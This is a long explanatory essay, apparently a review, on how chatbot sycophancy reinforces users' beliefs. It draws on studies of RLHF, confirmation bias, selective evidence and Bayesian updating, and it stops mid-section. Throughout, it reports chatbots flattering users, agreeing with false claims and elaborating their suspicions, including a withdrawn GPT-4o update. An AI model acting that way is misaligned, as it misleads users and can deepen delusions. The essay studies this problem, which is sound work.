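# How chatbot conversations can reinforce users' beliefs: confirmation bias, overvalued ideas and conformity

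## What it means for a chatbot to reinforce a belief

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about homework and computer code, but also about quarrels, symptoms, political opinions and private suspicions. The chatbots tend to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some users leave such conversations more certain of what they already believed. In a number of reported cases, the belief was or became a delusion, which in psychiatry means a fixed belief that does not change when evidence conflicts with it.

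A chatbot's agreement only partly explains why some people become more convinced of a belief, since many others hear a chatbot agree with them and think no more of it. The reason may lie in how people handle evidence, how much the belief matters to them, or how they respond to somebody else's opinion. It may also be none of these, because even a fair-minded reader can reach a wrong conclusion from a one-sided set of facts.

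### How a chatbot comes to agree

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that predicts text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a language model into an assistant. They first train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. They then give it a document in the form of a dialogue, which includes the user's message, and the model fills in the assistant's turn. In a further phase, post-training, they adjust the model so that its completions better match what they want from an assistant. Because the model continues text that includes the user's message, a user who opens with a grievance has already supplied a premise for the reply.

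During post-training, developers usually train chatbots on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any reply, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to give such replies higher scores. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies, which they had labelled on 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies.

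Training can amplify a model's slight tendency to agree with users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. Agreement rises to 73% when β is 1 and to 88% when β is 2. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, agreement stays below 3% when β is 1. Training of this kind magnifies a tendency the model already has, but has little effect if the model rarely agrees with mistaken users at the start.

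The same three researchers also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected replies for high reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

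In the best-known commercial case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal had probably amplified the behavior, together with other changes that weakened the main reward signal.

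In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 88.7% of the 106 researchers surveyed agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. The preference data support this less strongly than that figure might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies, and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, the difference was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about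 moral and interpersonal matters, which are close to the problems people bring to a chatbot after falling out with someone. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the difference was slightly negative for the same kind of claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect after training. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

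A chatbot may also agree with a user because it gives the user's assertion too much weight as information, which has little to do with approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual questions together with a false claim, and varied the claim's supposed source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. If so, a model that resists users may also reject good information from other sources. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, even though half of those suggestions were correct.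 These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the result may not carry over to advice about a quarrel, where training that rewards pleasing the user can have more influence.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose a worker suspects his colleagues of excluding him. Twice this month they have gone to lunch without inviting him, and he heard about one meeting only afterwards. He tells a chatbot about these events and his suspicion.

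The chatbot might agree that they do seem to be leaving him out. It might praise him for being perceptive. It might mirror him by repeating the phrase "freezing out" and matching his hurt tone, without saying whether he is right. Or it might elaborate, suggesting that perhaps the others divide up the next project at the lunches and perhaps the manager knows. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbot use, that writers use "sycophancy" for all four of these responses.

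There is good reason to distinguish agreeing with users from praising them. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreement with a false claim and praise of the user correspond to different patterns of internal activity in several language models. They could strengthen or weaken either behavior and leave the other almost unchanged. Developers who stop a chatbot from flattering users may therefore not make it any less likely to agree with false claims.

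Experts also apply the word "sycophantic" more readily to some behaviours than to others. When Ye and colleagues asked them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtle behaviours directed at the person, such as mirroring the user's style, averaged only 0.14 as a group, which is close to neutral. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues, by contrast, that existing classifications overlook emotional alignment with the user. Research is uneven too. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 deal with open agreement on checkable claims. The choice of definition can even reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of social validation.

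Elaboration deserves particular attention because, unlike simple agreement, it gives the user new things to believe. A reply that brings in the manager and the next project adds two claims to the belief the worker already held. Augustin and colleagues therefore treat elaboration and the mirroring of language as distinct from sycophancy itself, and suggest that the three may combine in what they call an "amplification spiral".

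Agreement is not always a fault, since the worker may be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, but a chatbot that has heard one side of an office dispute cannot know whether the situation calls for any of these. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal to compare the model in such cases with an ideal reasoner who has seen the same evidence. The worker's account is some evidence that his colleagues exclude him, because people who are excluded are more likely to say so than people who are not. An ideal reasoner would therefore move somewhat towards his view, and by this standard a reply that moves further is sycophantic.

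### How to tell that a belief has grown stronger

Reinforcement means that a belief the user held before the conversation is held more confidently, becomes more extreme or becomes more resistant to correction. Confidence is how sure the user is, and extremity is how far the user's position lies from the middle of the scale. For example, "they sometimes forget me" is a mild view and "they are trying to drive me out" is an extreme one. Confidence and extremity can differ, since a person can be quite certain of a mild view. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues that measure both. Participants stated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were before they talked to a chatbot, and the researchers looked for changes in each.

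Resistance to correction is harder to measure, because a more confident person will keep more of his belief even when he treats new evidence fairly. Suppose the worker learns that the second lunch was a birthday treat arranged at the last minute, and suppose this news is three times as likely if his colleagues are not excluding him as if they are. If he was 60% sure they were excluding him, Bayes' rule takes him down to 33%. If the chatbot had already brought him to 90%, the same rule leaves him at 75%, so he still believes it even though he has given the news its full weight. There would be a sign of resistance only if he stayed above that, at 88% for example. An experimenter therefore has to give the same contrary evidence to people who have and have not talked to the chatbot, and allow for how confident each of them was beforehand.

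A belief may also show in what someone does. Cheng and colleagues measured whether participants were willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The worker, for example, might ask a colleague about the lunches or apply for another job. Actions matter most to the other people involved, but they are an indirect measure of belief. He might send an angry email simply because the chatbot offered to draft one.

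Reinforcement differs from persuasion, which moves someone towards a new view. If the worker had asked why he felt tired on Mondays and come away suspecting his colleagues, the chatbot would have persuaded him, because he did not suspect them beforehand. A study that measures beliefs only after the conversation therefore cannot separate the two. A long conversation may well involve both, as the worker's did: he already suspected his colleagues, and the chatbot introduced the suspicion of the manager.

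The comparison group matters as much as the starting point. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user. Without the neutral version, a difference between the other two would not show whether agreement had strengthened a view or opposition had weakened it.

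### A hypothesis about the user

Augustin and colleagues start with what psychiatrists know about psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. People with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions on little evidence and to read too much intention into what others do, and an agreeable chatbot could plausibly make both tendencies worse. But some people in the reported cases had no earlier psychosis. The researchers suggest that the relevant vulnerabilities in these people "may have more in common with" non-psychotic phenomena than with the disorganised thought and language of schizophrenia.

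They give three examples. The first is confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The second is overvalued ideation, in which an understandable but emotionally charged belief comes to dominate a person's life beyond what reason supports. The third is susceptibility to social influence, which includes conformity, or changing one's judgement or behaviour to be closer to that of another person, group or agent.

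This is a cautious suggestion for others to test. It appears in a single sentence of a narrative review, which introduces the three with "e.g." The claim is also comparative, so it could be true even if the resemblance to any of them were slight. Later, the review says more strongly that the processes in previously healthy people "are driven by" social influence, confirmation bias and a failure of reality-testing, and it no longer lists overvalued ideas. Nothing between the two passages justifies the stronger claim. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established a causal link between chatbot use and a delusion.

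Their subject is also narrower than belief reinforcement in general. An experiment on healthy volunteers' views about gun control can show whether one of these tendencies occurs in ordinary conversation, but it applies to delusions only by analogy.

### What each explanation has to establish

Any of the three tendencies can explain why a user became surer of a belief only if people have that tendency, it operates when they talk to a chatbot, and it, rather than something else, made the belief stronger. Older psychology can support the first condition. The second is less certain for some tendencies than for others. People can search for evidence in a biased way on their own, so they should also be able to do it with a chatbot. But people often go along with colleagues because they have to face them the next day, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot.

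The last premise is the hardest to establish. A user may show bias in every question he asks and still have become more certain for another reason, such as receiving replies that contained only supporting facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops an explanation of this kind by treating sycophancy as a problem of sampling, meaning which evidence reaches the user.

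Suppose that after a week of evening conversations the worker has gone from 60% to 90% sure. If confirmation bias is responsible, both his questions and his reading should favor the belief. He asks for signs that colleagues are excluding someone, but never for ordinary reasons an invitation might not reach him. When the chatbot mentions that people often eat with whoever sits nearest, he skims the line or has forgotten it by morning. A more balanced chatbot would help him only up to a point, because he would still choose some of what he asks about and takes in.

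If his suspicion were an overvalued idea, it would show more in how much of his life it occupies than in any one question he asks. Perhaps he lost an earlier job after a falling-out. He lies awake thinking about the lunches and checks the office calendar at weekends. His friends are tired of hearing about it, so he takes it to the chatbot, which will discuss it at any hour. In that case, the chatbot's agreement should sway him a great deal on this belief but hardly at all on an ordinary question, such as whether the office needs a new printer.

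Conformity depends on him seeing the chatbot as having an opinion. He may take that opinion as evidence because the chatbot seems to know a lot about offices, which psychologists call informational influence. Or he may want to stay on good terms with it, which would be normative influence. In either case, the same sentences should convince him less in an anonymous leaflet. But he held the view before the chatbot agreed with it, so it is not obvious what he would be conforming to.

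Or he may have none of these weaknesses. He asked a reasonable question, received five true points in favour of his suspicion and none against it, and drew the conclusion they supported. If that fully explains his confidence, a stranger with no stake in the office who started at 60% and read the same replies should end up about as sure as he did.

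## Confirmation bias in what users ask and how they read the answers

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. A person can show the bias at one stage but not the others, so a study of how people word their questions to a chatbot cannot show how they read its answers.

Confirmation bias is mostly unintentional. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who held that the bias grows stronger when people have already committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when its source seems credible and when they want a particular conclusion. A conversation with a chatbot about a grievance may well meet all four conditions.

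### Looking for cases that fit

The classic experiment on biased search used an emotionally neutral task. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers go up. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times, because those sets also fit the true rule. To discover that the guess is wrong, they need to try a set that it rules out, such as 1, 2, 9. Six of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

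Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is really a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by checking cases where it predicts the effect will occur. People can do this without wanting to be proved right, and it is often the best way to discover that a hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a man has headaches on 10 days out of 100 and believes he gets one whenever he has drunk red wine the evening before, and at no other time. He drinks wine on 10 evenings, and headaches follow only five of them. If he checks a day after wine, he has a 50% chance of finding no headache, which counts against his theory. If he checks one of the other 90 days, he has only a 6% chance of finding a headache the theory can't explain. Checking the days after wine works better because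 both wine and headaches are uncommon.

The strategy fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the rule, so every case that fits the guess also fits the rule. The worker who suspects his colleagues may be in the same position. If he asks for signs that colleagues are excluding someone and then looks for them, he will probably find a few, since people miss lunches and hear late about meetings even in friendly offices. Wason also told participants truthfully when their numbers didn't fit the rule, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may not tell the worker when his suspicion doesn't fit the facts.

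Researchers also dispute how general the failure is. In experiments reported in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it. They used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypothesis, as in Wason's task. People who bring a chatbot their own theory are closer to the second situation.

### Reading mixed evidence

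Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, separate bias in forming questions from bias in attending to evidence. For the second, they cite a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper with 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one of which seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies, and they swapped the methods between them so that neither result always came with the better method. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, an uneven treatment of evidence that psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment and opponents said they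 had become more opposed.

Some unevenness in how people judge evidence is reasonable. If a bathroom scale shows that you have lost twenty kilos overnight, you have good reason to doubt the scale, and a student with good grounds for a view may likewise suspect a study that contradicts it. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this but thought the students were wrong to treat their uneven judgment of the two studies as further support for the belief that had produced it. One weakness of the result is that the students estimated their own attitude change.

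Confirmation bias also differs from wishful thinking. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) use "motivated reasoning" only for chains of thought that end in a comforting conclusion. The worker presumably wants his colleagues to like him, so if he collects evidence that they don't, he is confirming an unwelcome belief. The two can occur together, for instance if he finds it less painful to blame his colleagues than to think that he is dull company.

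### How the wording of a question affects the answer

Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies on what they call the narrow search effect. People choose search terms that lean towards what they already believe, the search tool returns results that match those terms, and people keep beliefs that the search might otherwise have changed. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as nuclear energy and bitcoin and then wrote a search term. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic, and the direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation rose to 0.34 in a second group, who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, which fits the view that the bias is unintentional.

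Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards leaned toward the phrase they had searched for. The researchers then repeated the experiment for one of the topics, caffeine, but secretly showed everyone the same balanced results. The difference between the groups disappeared, so the search results had changed people's beliefs, not the phrase itself.

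In one of the studies, 774 participants each read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to one of two opposite queries. Afterwards, their beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which query's answer they had read, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. But participants read a single prepared answer and could not ask follow-up questions. The queries were also assigned at random, so the study shows that a one-sided question can affect beliefs, but not that users' own bias leads them to ask one.

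Another study examined both what people ask and how the answers affect their beliefs, though with Google rather than a chatbot. After searching for caffeine in their own words, people who had started one point apart in their beliefs ended 0.64 points apart on average. When everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", they ended 0.55 points apart. The effect is real but small, as the direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. The rest had other sources, including people's sensible reluctance to let a single search overturn what they already know.

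A woman who drinks three cups of coffee a day has begun to notice her heartbeat at night and suspects the coffee. She might ask a chatbot, "Why is coffee bad for your heart?" She has assumed the harm and asked only for reasons. The chatbot can give her several true ones: caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours, give some people palpitations and spoil sleep. It can answer her question without mentioning the dose or the many studies in which moderate coffee drinkers have no more heart disease than other people.

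She could instead ask, "How do three cups of coffee a day affect the heart, for better or worse?" A good answer has to weigh the short-term effects against the long-term findings for that much coffee. It may also mention other causes of palpitations, one of which she might need to know about.

"Is coffee bad for your heart?" lies between the two. It is a positive test because it names only the harm, but the chatbot can simply answer "no", whereas it can give that answer to the "why" question only by rejecting the premise. Leung and Urminsky's caffeine searches give some idea of how much such differences matter. On a seven-point scale where higher meant healthier, people rated caffeine at 5.06 after searching for its benefits, 3.51 after searching for its risks and 4.43 after searching for both.

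The chatbot's design can weaken or strengthen the effect of a leading question. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI version of Bing sometimes turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons, but the narrow search effect for caffeine still appeared there. They also built two chatbots to answer people's own questions about age and thinking ability. One gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of similar length. The 793 participants found the two equally useful, but those who received balanced answers left with a more favourable view of how thinking ability changes with age. This suggests that they did not simply ignore information that did not fit their question.

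Users can also keep steering a chatbot's answers as the conversation goes on. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary patient who fears conventional treatment and moves, turn by turn, towards "quantum therapy". The standard ChatGPT of the time responded sympathetically but pointed out the lack of scientific support. A custom version, which the researchers had set up to be more engaging, echoed the patient's enthusiasm. Because the patient is imaginary, the example cannot show how often real patients behave like this, but it does show that the same leading remarks can get very different answers depending on how the chatbot is set up.

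### Searching by conversation

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people search more one-sidedly when they use a chatbot. They had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as student debt or universal health care, and write a short essay on it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, either with or without references in its answers. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The search-engine group scored 1.5% on a measure of how far people's queries favoured their existing views, while the two chatbot groups scored 15% and 16%. Adding references made no difference, and people rarely clicked on them.

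People may ask chatbots more one-sided questions partly because they write in whole sentences, which leave more room for opinion than keywords do. One participant called American colleges greedy and overpriced before asking the question. The more one-sided questions did not measurably change participants' attitudes on the topic. However, the chatbot groups showed a wider gap between their agreement with a new article on their own side and their agreement with one on the other side, so the search may have affected how they read afterwards.

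In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot that favoured their existing view. These people scored 43% for one-sided querying, compared with 16% for those given a neutral chatbot and 12% for those given one that opposed their view. The agreeing chatbot had only a slight effect on attitudes, and people did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Users' own bias may not explain the whole difference in querying. Someone who has just read three arguments for sanctuary cities will naturally ask about those arguments next, and the researchers would count that as a query in favour. Each person also asked only three or four questions, so the experiment cannot show what happens over weeks.

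Those chatbots looked up passages for each question the user typed. Newer ones often plan and run a series of searches, so a user's guess can bias a search he never sees. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted a hypothesis before the AI searched a balanced set of documents. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the loss varied greatly between models. In Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model, the hypothesis mainly affected which documents it opened. Other models, including Anthropic's Haiku, made their errors after opening the documents. A correct guess generally improved accuracy. The harm could come from something like confirmation bias in the model, from sycophancy or from ordinary trust in the user, and the tests do not show which. Whatever the cause, a leading question may now do more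 damage than it could in 2024, because it can influence the choice of evidence as well as the summary.

### When the answer agrees

The most direct evidence about interpretation comes from studies, several of them involving professionals, in which people make a judgement, receive advice from an AI and then judge again. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and psychology students received recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

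Rosenbacke (2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI are wrong in the same way. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI prediction shown. When the prediction was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it counted for more in the final answer than the first estimate did (weights of 0.60 and 0.25). When the prediction was further away, the two had about equal weight.

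The researchers concluded that confirmation bias was at work, but the evidence is weaker than those weights suggest. They analysed only cases in which the final answer was wrong, and it is hard to tell which of two nearby numbers a person relied on. A simpler measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the experts moved towards the prediction was 0.55 for close predictions and 0.49 for distant ones. Most of the experts had fifteen years' experience, and someone with that much experience may be right to distrust a prediction far from her own.

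Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested 81 lay people, who are closer to ordinary chatbot users than experts are. Each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The recommendation matched their first choice half the time, whatever it was. Confidence rose by 0.96 points after a match and fell by only 0.09 after a mismatch. A human-sounding voice had no more effect than a mechanical one.

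People who heard a contrary recommendation changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, so they were hardly ignoring the bad news. An unbiased reasoner could also produce much of this pattern. Suppose someone thinks one diagnosis is 50% likely and the other two 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong answer. If the AI agrees with her, by Bayes' rule she should become 82% sure of her diagnosis. If it names one of the others, she should switch to that one and be 61% sure of it. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis therefore rises a lot after agreement and a little after disagreement, without any bias. The people who switched in the experiment did become slightly more confident, by 0.24 points.

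Bias is more likely to show among participants who kept their first diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than it rose when the AI agreed. This could be confirmation bias, but these participants may also have trusted the AI least to begin with. Either way, they were judging an invented patient from a scripted recording, and could not argue with it as they might with a chatbot.

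Some behaviour in real chatbot sessions also suggests confirmation bias. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's first experiment, people spent an average of 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that did not. But the times varied enormously from person to person, and people may have spent longer on an answer because they enjoyed it, were checking it carefully or had more to read.

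### What users remember

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues list recall as one way confirmation bias shapes people's use of health information, but they do not test it. None of the chatbot experiments described above tested people's memory of an answer either. The closest evidence comes from Sharma, Liao and Xiao, whose participants wrote essays on a separate page after they had finished searching. The essays favoured the participants' original views to about the same degree whether they had used the search engine or the neutral chatbot. But the essays may reflect what the participants wanted to argue as well as what they remembered.

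A direct test would give believers and doubters the same balanced answer and ask them several days later to list its points. It would also need to record whether they had reopened the conversation, because rereading the transcript can correct a one-sided memory.

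## How selective evidence can mislead a user who has no bias

A user can become surer of a false belief even if he searches for evidence fairly, reads it fairly and remembers all of it. This can happen when a chatbot picks out facts, even true ones, because they fit his view and he takes them for a fair sample. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give an example about intermittent fasting. An enthusiast who asks about the evidence learns that studies have found benefits for weight, while a sceptic who asks learns that studies have found no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both answers could be accurate, and each person has some reason to feel more confident afterwards.

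### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief held at 60% has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

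The worker who suspects his colleagues of excluding him might start at 50%, which is odds of 1. If they are excluding him, they might leave for lunch without a word on three days out of five. If they aren't, they might still do so on two days out of five, because people are busy and forget. What happens on any one day is therefore weak evidence. If they leave without a word today, the rule multiplies his odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), which is 1.5, and he should now be 60% sure. If they ask him along tomorrow, the rule divides his odds by 1.5 and he is back at 50%.

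Suppose that a chatbot mentions only events that support his suspicion, and that each has the same strength. After three events he is 77% sure, and after six he is 92% sure. After twelve, his odds are 1.5 to the twelfth power, or about 130 to 1, and he is more than 99% sure. If his colleagues are not in fact excluding him, a typical fair sample of twelve events would have contained about five that supported the suspicion and seven that counted against it. That sample would have lowered his confidence from 50% to 31%.

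He multiplied correctly but should not have used 1.5, which is the right number for an event he comes across by chance. If the chatbot would have found something supportive to say whether or not his colleagues were excluding him, its reply is not evidence either way, and he should multiply by 1. He is wrong about how the evidence reached him, and he would make the same mistake about a belief he disliked or didn't care about. His error therefore differs from confirmation bias, even though it leads him to the same conclusion.

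### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths consider a chatbot that offers examples one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. They conclude that a user who follows Bayes' rule and believes the examples are a fair sample grows increasingly confident in the hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth.

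A short calculation shows why there is no progress. Suppose the user is considering several hypotheses and gives each one, h, a probability p(h). He raises one of them with the chatbot, choosing each hypothesis as often as he believes it. The chatbot replies with an item of evidence, d, drawn from what that hypothesis predicts. The overall probability of hearing d is then

p(d) = Σ p(h) p(d|h),

where p(d|h) is the probability of d if h is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. When he hears d, Bayes' rule changes his belief in h to p(h) p(d|h) ÷ p(d). To find his average new belief, multiply this by p(d), the probability of hearing that item, and add up the results for every item the chatbot might offer. The two p(d) terms cancel, which leaves p(h) times the sum of p(d|h) over all the items. That sum is 1, so his average new belief is p(h), exactly what it was before. The truth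 does not enter into the calculation at all, because the chatbot's reply depends only on what the user already thinks.

The worker's case gives the same result in numbers. If he is 60% confident that he is being excluded, he raises that possibility 60% of the time and an innocent explanation 40% of the time. The probability of hearing something that supports exclusion is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Hearing it would raise his confidence to 69%, and hearing the opposite would lower it to 50%, so on average it would stay at 60%. If he had received fair evidence about an office that was not excluding him, his confidence would have fallen on average to just under 58%, a little closer to the truth.

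An unchanged average can hide large changes in individuals. Imagine a hundred such workers, all 60% sure that their colleagues exclude them, whose chatbots each settle on one hypothesis and keep drawing evidence from it. Sixty chatbots settle on exclusion and forty on the innocent explanation. After enough replies, sixty workers are nearly certain that their colleagues exclude them and forty are nearly certain that they don't, but the average is still about 60%.

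The result here is the same whether the chatbot fixes the hypothesis at the start or chooses it afresh each round. This reconciles the claim about growing confidence, which seems to need a fixed hypothesis, with the claim about the average, which needs one that varies with the user's beliefs. If the chatbot chooses afresh, a worker who happens to hear support early on becomes surer, so he raises the possibility of exclusion more often and hears more support for it. Any sequence of replies is as probable as it would be if the chatbot had picked one hypothesis at the start, in proportion to his initial belief. The hundred workers would again split about sixty to forty.

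It matters much more whether the user really raises each hypothesis in proportion to his belief in it. People who suspect something tend to ask about it. If every worker at 60% always asks about exclusion, the average rises to 61.5% after a single reply and keeps rising until they are all nearly certain. This moves the average towards whatever they already favoured, which is progress only if they were right. The result about no progress therefore applies to users who ask about their doubts in proportion to how strongly they hold them. Selective evidence can lead other users further from the truth than they were at the start.

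### An experiment with number rules

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 participants, using a version of Wason's number task in which the rule was "even numbers" and an AI supplied examples. Participants rated how likely their guess was to be right over three rounds. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might receive 20, 22, 24 from an agreeable AI, which fits both her guess and the true rule. A random set of even numbers, such as 48, 6, 90, would have shown her that her guess was wrong.

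The researchers divided the participants into five groups. Among those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions, 5.9% discovered the rule, and confidence in their guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points from the first round to the last. Among those who received random even numbers, 29.5% discovered the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the group using an AI instructed to confirm their guesses, and fell by 20.6 points in the group using one instructed to disconfirm them.

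The ordinary chatbot and the one instructed to confirm did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence. Batista and Griffiths also described the two as statistically equivalent, both in confidence and in how many people discovered the rule. But an equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin the researchers choose, and the margins here were wide. For confidence, the margin was 11.3 points in either direction, about twice the whole rise in the ordinary chatbot's group. For discovery, it was 11.9 percentage points, about twice that group's discovery rate. The tests can rule out a very large difference between the two chatbots, but the ordinary one could still be noticeably less confirming.

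Dropout rates also differed between groups. If people who found the random numbers frustrating were more likely to give up, those who stayed may have been more persistent, which probably helps in solving a puzzle. This could have inflated the difference in discovery rates, though the effect would have to be strong to explain a fivefold gap.

The participants did not need to be biased for this result to appear, although *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias. The AI chose the examples, and people who saw numbers that contradicted their guess lost confidence in it very quickly. Strongly biased people should have lost confidence more slowly. However, little was at stake, and the contradiction was obvious because 48, 6, 90 does not rise by two, whereas a missed lunch invitation can be interpreted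 in many ways. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that people may hold political and social beliefs more firmly than a guess about numbers, which could make those beliefs harder to change. They add that the effect could also be stronger on such subjects if developers have trained chatbots to avoid giving offence about them.

A real chatbot also cannot give the kind of help that the random numbers gave. The researchers knew the rule and could draw examples from it. A chatbot discussing the worker's office has no information that settles whether his colleagues are excluding him, so it has no known rule to draw examples from. At best, it can look for considerations on both sides.

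### A conversation with a bot that picks its facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) use simulations to study delusional spirals, in which a user grows more and more confident of something false over a long exchange. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, sets out their model and runs it again. There are two possibilities, only one of which is true, and the user begins by thinking them equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

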